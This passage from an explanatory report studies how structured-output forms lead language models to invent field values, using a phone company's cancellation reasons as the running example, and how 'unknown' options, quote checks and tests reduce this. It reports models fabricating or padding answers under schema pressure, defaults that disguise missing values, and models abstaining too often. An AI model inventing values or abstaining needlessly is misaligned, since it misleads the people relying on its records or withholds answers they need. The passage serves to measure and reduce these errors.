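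Some developers accept approximate matches. *Ontology-Guided Knowledge Graph Construction from Structured Metadata and Climate Science Publications* (2026) required a similarity of 80% and counted 7.7% of its evidence passages as hallucinated, or 1.4% after excluding passages in which the model had interpreted a table or figure. This tolerance is risky for checking the reasons customers gave, because "The price was a problem" and "The price was not a problem" are 92% alike by a common measure.

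Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Meet Vibration Testing for LEO Constellation Satellites*, give the most detailed account of the benefits and drawbacks. They had two models fill in a 76-field form from five versions of the Chinese records of a satellite test, with a quotation for every value that wasn't null. A program then checked the values and set any that failed to null. All of one model's remaining values were correct, as were nearly all of the other's. However, 53 of the 61 values that the program removed had also been correct, typically with abbreviated or incomplete quotations. Most of the form's answers were in the records, so the models had few to invent. On messages like Dana's, the check would probably catch more invented values for each correct one it removed.

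A simple search would miss one of their errors. The records gave 65 g as the limit on the structure's response to the shaking. One model also entered 65 g as the threshold for aborting the test, which the records never stated. The quotation it gave was real and contained the same number, so the general check accepted the entry. Only a special rule that required words about aborting removed it. Wu and colleagues finalised such rules after seeing the errors, so the rules may do less well on new records.

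Checking quotations also can't detect what the model left out. If a customer complains about both the price and the helpdesk, a record that quotes only the complaint about the price still passes. Wu and colleagues found that comparing two models' answers caught such omissions.

Exact matching also works badly when the evidence is spread out, as when a customer writes, "I rang four times in May. Nobody called back. So I'm off." In *A Large-Scale, Cross-Disciplinary Corpus of Systematic Reviews* (2026), strict checks often rejected correct values that drew on several sentences. Wu and colleagues therefore allowed an ellipsis in a quotation if every fragment appeared in the source in the right order.

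### Asking first whether the answer is there

The status field relies on the idea that a model invents less if it first decides whether there is anything to report. No published study seems to compare a status field with a plain null in the same form. The nearest evidence comes from systems that use one request to ask whether there is anything to report and another to ask what it is.

Sommer, Till and Matthes (2026), in *sebis at CRF Filling 2026*, used a 27-billion-parameter medical model to fill in forms from hospital notes about patients with breathing problems. Most of the right answers were "unknown". For each item, the model first answered only "y" or "n" to whether the note contained the information. If it answered "n", the program recorded "unknown" and never asked for a value. If it answered "y", the model received the list of options, which still included "unknown". The researchers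 tested this check with and without ten worked examples in the prompt:

| Method | Overall score (1 is perfect) | Correct values | False values | Missed values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One request | 0.330 | 7.4% | 92.4% | 0.3% |
| Check, then value | 0.423 | 26.2% | 66.0% | 7.9% |
| One request with examples | 0.572 | 40.0% | 50.5% | 9.5% |
| Check, then value, with examples | 0.604 | 40.6% | 44.7% | 14.8% |

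The percentages in each row add up to about 100, so they seem to be shares of all correct, false and missed values combined. The check reduced false values both times and increased missed ones. Worked examples helped more than the check, but they came from the same small training set as the test notes, which may have inflated those scores. On the competition's hidden test, the full method scored 0.55.

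Small models may not be able to make this judgement. Yoon, Ashraf and colleagues (2025) tried a similar method in *Scaling Open-Weight Large Language Models for Hydropower Regulatory Information Extraction*. The model answered "yes", "no" or "maybe" for each field, then extracted a value unless the answer was "no". They report that validation methods were ineffective in their smaller models and became usable at 14 billion parameters. They tested no model between 3 and 14 billion, so the change could come anywhere in that range.

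*Beyond Logprobs* (2026) uses two requests differently, with one asking for the value of each field and the other asking what the document contains that could fill the fields. If only the field-by-field request produces a value, the system treats that value as less reliable. For the phone company, the second request could be "List anything the customer says about why they are leaving". An empty list for Dana would be a reason to doubt "too expensive".

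The best isolated test of null used a *diffusion language model*, which starts with a row of blanks and fills them in over several steps, in any order, instead of writing from left to right. In *Unveiling the Potential of Diffusion Large Language Model in Controllable Generation*, Xiong, Cai and colleagues (2025) had such a model extract names, dates and occupations from biographies, and counted the share of fields containing information that the text didn't support. With an ordinary prompt, the share was 40.4%. When they gave the model a template with blanks after the field names, it rose to 46.5%. When they also told the model to use null for missing information, it fell to 34.0%.

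The fair comparison is between the two templates, because the ordinary prompt also allowed null. The drop from 46.5% to 34.0% may have two causes, because the model used null both to mark unknown values and to fill leftover blanks when a value was shorter than the space for it. A model that writes from left to right has no leftover blanks to fill, so it might benefit less. Even with null, about a third of the fields contained unsupported information.

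### Letting code explain the gap

A program can sometimes give the reason for a missing answer more reliably than the model can. In *PassiveQA* (Baidya, 2026), a model decides whether to answer a question, ask for more details or abstain. If it abstains, ordinary code picks one of three explanations: the question is too vague, the stored knowledge covers the topic but doesn't connect to the question, or the required information is missing altogether. A language model then puts the explanation into a polite sentence. If that sentence has fewer than 20 characters, the program replaces it with a fixed one that gives the same explanation.

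Monperrus's software also has a 20-character minimum, but it asks the model for a longer reason when the first is too short. Baidya's instead uses something the program has already established, so a short answer doesn't push the model to invent more.

The code's explanation describes the state of the stored knowledge, which may not be what led the model to abstain, so it may not faithfully explain that decision. It also helps only when the model abstains, which it did for 58.1% of the questions where it should have. Baidya didn't test the explanations separately.

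The phone company can use the method for Dana. The model outputs "not_stated", and the software looks up how she cancelled. If she sent an email, the software records "not asked". If she used a web form and left the question blank, it records that she left it blank.

### Fields for the model's own actions

When the model closes Dana's account, the form can ask for things that somebody can check, in place of a reason:

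```json
{
  "instruction_id": "cancellations-2",
  "evidence_quote": "please cancel my mobile plan from 1 March",
  "action_summary": "Close account 48213 from 1 March",
  "account_number": "48213",
  "new_status": "closed"
}
```

A program can check that instruction `cancellations-2` exists and covers closing accounts, and that the quotation is in Dana's message. An approver can compare the summary with the values below it. The three descriptive fields come before the action so that they can influence it.

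None of them shows what caused the action, since the model could cite `cancellations-2` whatever had led it to close the account. But the record no longer presents a guess about the cause as a fact. The software can also log which files and messages the model received, so that nobody has to rely on the model's account of them. That log still can't show which ones influenced the action.

`instruction_id` should accept null, because some actions have no instruction behind them. The software can then hold those actions until a person approves them. ConnectOnion's change from `reason` to `summary` and Anthropic's advice to ask for evidence support this approach, but both are based on practitioners' experience. There seems to be no published test of whether such fields reduce fabrication or improve approvals.

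### Validators, retries and defaults

A schema that allows "unknown" helps little if the next program rejects that answer. Minimum lengths for reasons and minimum counts should apply only when the status is "stated". *Padding to k* (2026) asked models to list all the requests in a document, with a schema that sometimes required more items than the document contained. Even when a model had listed a document's requests perfectly without a minimum, adding one made it pad about 35% of its lists. Most of the padding was real text from the document, so checking that each item appears there wouldn't have caught it.

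A model asked to retry a field should be allowed to answer null. *From Judgments to Issues* (2026) describes a system that extracts legal arguments from court judgments and reruns the model until each reference has one of four permitted types. None of the four means "unclear", so a reference that fits none of them can pass only under a wrong label. The system handles invented references better, because a program searches the source for each reference and deletes any it can't find. Wu and colleagues retried only once, and only for the fields that had failed. For the phone company, the error message could be "That quotation is not in the message. Copy the exact words, or answer not_stated with null in the other two fields."

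Default values can hide the fact that a model does not know. The clearest example is the rule in *SO-Bench* that fills an unanswerable closed-list field with the first option. Unless the schema names another default, the same rule turns a missing number into 0, a missing yes-or-no answer into "false" and a missing date into 1 January 1970. If a list needs at least three items, the model must supply three placeholders. The prompt includes the instruction "Never hallucinate values", but a reader who sees 0 complaints can't tell whether the customer has never complained or the number was missing.

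The benchmark's creators followed the same rule when they prepared the correct answers. A model that enters "too expensive" for Dana because that value comes first would therefore score a point, while one that leaves the field empty would not. They also used the rule in their own models' training data, which could teach a model to hide missing values.

A developer can make such a rule harmless by putting "not_stated" first in the list, as the new form does in `reason_status`, or by naming it as the default. The 1970 date also appears outside the benchmark, in the forum thread about the invoice form. The user had told the model to leave fields at their default values, and a reply pointed out that the 1970 in the output was the default.

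Programs that later handle the answers can also add defaults. A database that doesn't accept null may store "other", and a spreadsheet may turn an empty cell into 0. Wu and colleagues' first check never substitutes a default for a missing value, and the phone company's software should follow the same rule at every step, including the manager's chart. For the 1,000 customers in the earlier example, the chart should show that 600 gave no reason and 400 gave one, including 100 who blamed the price.

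## What does an "unknown" option cost, and how can one tell whether it works?

The new form makes it as easy for the model to enter "not_stated" for a customer who gave a reason as for Dana, who didn't. Some customers bury the reason in a long complaint or spread it over several sentences, and the model may enter "not_stated" instead of extracting it. The company then loses a true reason, and probably nobody will notice, because a clerk has no cause to reread a message marked as giving none. The losses may also fall unevenly. If complaints about the helpdesk tend to be long and complaints about the price short, the manager's chart will understate the trouble with the helpdesk.

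A required field avoids this because a model that has to pick an answer will usually pick the right one when the message contains a reason. Four models did so every time Usman gave them a ticket with its transcript. If most customers state a reason, an "unknown" option could remove more true reasons than invented ones from the company's data.

Survey researchers have argued for decades about whether to offer people "don't know", for much the same reasons.

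### Opinions about a law that never existed

George Bishop and colleagues (1980) asked people in the Cincinnati area about a Public Affairs Act that didn't exist, and 33% took a side, according to *Nonattitudes*, Smith's 1981 review of such research. In one of Bishop's experiments, offering the answer "haven't thought much about this issue" cut the share who gave an opinion from 24% to 4%, HuffPost reports. When HuffPost and the polling firm YouGov repeated the question online in 2013 with "unsure" as an option, 15% still took a side.

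Many of these people seem to have worked out an answer from the wording. Smith describes a question about the Monetary Control Act, a real but very obscure American law on bank regulation. Many people apparently took it for a measure against inflation and supported it for that reason. A model that reads the field name `cancellation_reason` and a line about a higher bill has similar clues.

Andersen, Mayerl and colleagues (2023), in *Pseudo-Opinions in Online Surveys*, measured how the clues interact with a "don't know" option. They asked 1,288 people in Germany whether they had a positive or negative opinion of 14 organisations, six of them invented. Half could choose "don't know", while the rest could avoid giving an opinion only by clicking "continue" without answering.

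Without the option, about 85% of respondents gave an opinion of the "Environmental Court" and about 40% gave one of the "Herbert-Schmaar-Foundation", whose name gives no hint of its work. With the option, the shares fell to about 63% and 8%. The option removed four-fifths of the opinions about the foundation but only a quarter of those about the court. People took about three seconds to answer on average, and the quicker answers were more likely to be invented opinions. That counts against the idea that people think hard about what an unfamiliar name could mean.

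The rates vary widely between studies. *Fictitious issues revisited* (Sturgis and Smith, 2010) found that a significant minority of the British public would evaluate policy issues that didn't exist. Andersen and colleagues put that minority at 10% to 15%, and cite two other studies with rates of about 70%.

### Does "don't know" lose real opinions?

Questions about invented laws can only measure the benefit of a "no opinion" option, because nobody has a real opinion that the option could keep them from giving. Krosnick and colleagues (2002) studied the drawbacks, using face-to-face and telephone interviews from around 1990. They found that the option encouraged people to avoid the effort of forming and expressing an opinion. It reduced the number of usable answers without improving the quality of the rest. Many survey organisations have followed Krosnick and colleagues' advice not to offer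 it, according to *Estimating public opinion from surveys* (Elkjær and Wlezien, 2024).

Elkjær and Wlezien tested that advice online with 4,810 Americans. Everyone answered eight questions about whether they supported or opposed a policy, and everyone could skip a question. A random half also had a "don't know" option. In that half, 15% of the answers were "don't know" or skips, and on the estate tax question the share was 38.5%. In the other half, people skipped 10 questions out of 19,240, or 0.05%. One participant, who answered the estate tax question once with "don't know" available and once without it, wrote to complain that the answer given without it was "forced and therefore invalid".

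The results partly support Krosnick and colleagues. Among people who gave an opinion, offering a "don't know" option moved the balance between support and opposition by only about one percentage point on average, which could be chance. But the changes were larger among people who knew little about politics. Without the option, they split almost evenly on whether to keep the estate tax. With it, 39% of those who gave an opinion wanted to keep the tax. The balance hardly changed among people who knew a lot about politics. An average over all messages could likewise mislead a developer, because an "unknown" option may mainly affect the short or confusing ones.

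The near-total absence of skipped questions also suggests that permission to leave a form field blank is a poor substitute for a visible "don't know". Verma's models almost never left out a field either, though they usually had something to enter.

People who answer "don't know" may also have something to report. In a survey about wind energy that Smith cites, interviewers classed 45.2% of the "don't know" answers as ambivalent, meaning the person couldn't choose between the alternatives. This is a good reason to give the model "unclear" as an option as well as "not stated".

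Like models, people answer from clues when a question assumes that they have an answer. Krosnick and colleagues explain people's "don't know" answers by the effort of thinking, whereas a model doesn't get bored near the end of a questionnaire but can be made too ready to abstain by its training and instructions. A person asked about a tax can also form an opinion on the spot, which may then be a real opinion, but a model can't work out Dana's reason by thinking longer, because her message doesn't give it. The survey results are therefore grounds for measuring both fabricated answers and unnecessary abstentions in models, but the rates found in people don't carry over.

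### Why doctors override alerts

Hospital software often warns a doctor who prescribes a risky drug or dose, and asks for a reason if the doctor overrides the warning. The doctor presumably knows the reason, so this is a fairer test of whether required fields collect true reasons.

*Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* (Alsaidan, Portlock and colleagues, 2022) examined 4.2 million overrides at two Saudi hospitals where doctors had to choose a reason from a menu. The most common entry, at 43.4%, was "physician approved override", which records only that a physician overrode the alert. Another 37.7% were "no overridden reason selected". The study describes this both as a menu choice and as the absence of one, so some of these entries may have been a default. Doctors typed their own text for 13,461 overrides, and 68% of those entries were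 nonsense such as "CCCC" or "Gjgfh".

More than a third of the overrides thus had no reason on record, as critics of an easy way out would predict. But removing that entry would probably have produced more of the empty phrases that doctors were already choosing. Pharmacists reviewed 307 overrides and judged 79% of them appropriate, so a poor entry doesn't show that the decision was poor. In many cases the doctor probably had a good reason that the form didn't record.

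American primary care doctors used the vague options in a similar way. Of 496 overrides in *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, 98 had the reason "other", and only 18 had a free-text explanation. The most common reason was "will monitor as recommended", which is also a common answer in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, a review of 23 studies. Unlike "physician approved override", that entry can be checked later, because monitoring creates its own records.

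Unlike models, doctors have a motive to click through alerts. On the Saudi wards, the software raised more than three alerts for every drug ordered. The software's part is more similar in the two cases, since a program that accepts "CCCC" as a reason will also accept a fluent reason that a model made up.

### When models abstain too often

For models, the measured loss from adding an "unknown" option ranges from almost nothing in the Estonian case histories to about a third of the answers in the true/false questions, where models abstained 34.5% of the time. Gu and colleagues' trained models and Sommer and colleagues' two-step check fall in between. The tasks and the ways of counting differ too much for an average to be meaningful.

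Caution learned in training may not carry over to new material. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) compares two ways of making a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model selective about factual questions. One trains the model itself to choose between answering and abstaining, and the other uses a separate selector to decide which answers to keep. The paper tests both on two sets of questions, and it distinguishes getting better at selecting answers from showing that a model abstains reliably across datasets. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites earlier findings that abstention learned from examples transfers poorly between subjects and that further training can erode it.

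Untrained models vary just as much. In *AbstentionBench*, models recognised almost all the unanswerable questions in one set and almost none in another. Larger models were hardly better on average. A developer therefore needs figures for the specific form the model will fill in.

### Counting both errors

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 customers cancel in another month, and 600 state a reason while 400 don't. Assume that when a customer has stated a reason and the model reports one, it reports the right one. With the new form, the model answers "not stated" for 90% of the 400 customers who gave no reason. It also wrongly answers "not stated" for 5% of the 600 who gave one.

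| | Required reason | With "not stated" |
|---|---|---|
| True reasons recorded | 600 | 570 |
| Invented reasons recorded | 400 | 40 |
| "Not stated", correctly | 0 | 360 |
| "Not stated", but the customer gave a reason | 0 | 30 |
| Invented share of the recorded reasons | 40% | 6.6% |

The option removes 360 invented reasons and loses 30 true ones. Let I be the harm done by an invented reason and L the harm done by losing a true one. The required field costs 400 × I, and the new form costs 40 × I + 30 × L. The new form is cheaper as long as

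30 × L < 360 × I

so a lost reason would have to do more than 12 times as much harm as an invented one before the required field came out ahead. This is the guess-or-abstain calculation again, applied to a whole batch of messages instead of a single answer.

The result is sensitive to the assumptions, so the table below changes them one at a time, still for 1,000 customers. The last column gives a threshold. If a lost reason is more than that many times as harmful as an invented one, the required field is the better choice.

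| Customers giving no reason | "Not stated" when right | "Not stated" when wrong | Inventions avoided | True reasons lost | Limit for L ÷ I |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 90% | 5% | 360 | 30 | 12 |
| 400 | 90% | 34.5% | 360 | 207 | 1.7 |
| 400 | 10% | 5% | 40 | 30 | 1.3 |
| 40 | 90% | 5% | 36 | 48 | 0.75 |

In the last row, nearly everyone states a reason, and the objection to the "unknown" option holds. The model makes errors at the same rate as in the first row, but so few messages lack a reason that the option loses more true reasons than it prevents invented ones. A company whose web page already makes customers choose a reason is in roughly this position.

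For the phone company, a lost reason probably does less harm than an invented one. The manager can still estimate the share of each kind of reason from the 570 true ones, as long as the 30 lost ones aren't all of one kind. If all 30 were complaints about support and only 100 customers had made such complaints, the company would have lost 30% of its support complaints, but only 5% of all reasons.

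For a drug company that reads messages from patients who have stopped a medicine, an invented "side effects" may waste a telephone call, while a lost mention of chest pain could delay the discovery of a danger. L could well be more than 12 times I in this case. Even then, the required field is the better choice only if nobody can review the records. With the "not stated" option, staff can find the 30 lost reasons by reading the 390 messages marked that way, whereas with the required field they would have to read all 1,000 messages to find the 400 invented reasons.

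### How to test a form

A developer has to measure the two error rates on messages whose right answers are known. They can collect real messages that state a reason and make a copy of each with the reason deleted. The copy of Tom's message would no longer mention the price but would otherwise be the same, so any difference between the model's two answers would come from the missing reason or from chance. Deleting words can leave an odd gap, so the test should also include messages like Dana's that never gave a reason. Two people should agree on the right answer for each message before the test.

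The set needs hard cases in which the reason is spread over several sentences, to test whether the model answers "unknown" even though a reason is there. It also needs messages that give no reason but mention a detail that could be mistaken for one, such as a recent price rise, to check whether the model still invents a reason.

The test should use the same model version, instructions, schema, filter and retries as the finished system, since each of these can change the answer. Every result then falls into one of these cells:

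| Model's answer | The message gives a reason | The message gives no reason |
|---|---|---|
| The stated reason | Correct | (not possible) |
| Some other reason | Wrong reason | Invented reason |
| "Not stated" | Lost reason | Correct |
| Output the software can't use | Format failure | Format failure |

One rate is the number of invented reasons divided by the number of messages without a reason, and the other is the number of lost reasons divided by the number of messages with one. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly scores reasoning models on both abstention on unanswerable questions and accuracy on answerable ones. Usman's published result for tickets with a transcript covers required fields, so it doesn't show how often a model overuses the unknown option.

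Developers should count format failures separately, because otherwise a model that returns nothing usable can look honest. Haiku never invented a reaction in Usman's strictest form, but it never returned a usable record either. Suppose 100 messages give no reason, and a model breaks the format on 30 of them and invents a reason for 7 of the other 70. Its fabrication rate is 7% of all the messages but 10% of those it answered, and the developer should report both figures. Wrong reasons should also be counted separately, since an unknown option doesn't help a model that misreads the message.

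Small tests give imprecise error rates. If one reason is lost in 20 messages, the measured rate is 5%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 24%. Ten in 200 is also 5%, but it narrows the range to about 3% to 9%. The test set usually has equal numbers of messages with and without a reason, so the developer then has to apply the two measured rates to the real mix of messages, as in the tables above.

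These pairs can't test a `reasoning` field about the model's own action, because deleting Dana's request would remove the action along with its supposed reason. Tests of such a field need to change one possible influence at a time.

A result for one model, field and subject may not hold for another. Sonnet, for example, had opposite results on Usman's posts and tickets. The developer should therefore run the test separately for `cancellation_reason` and `refusal_reason`, and repeat it whenever the vendor replaces the model.
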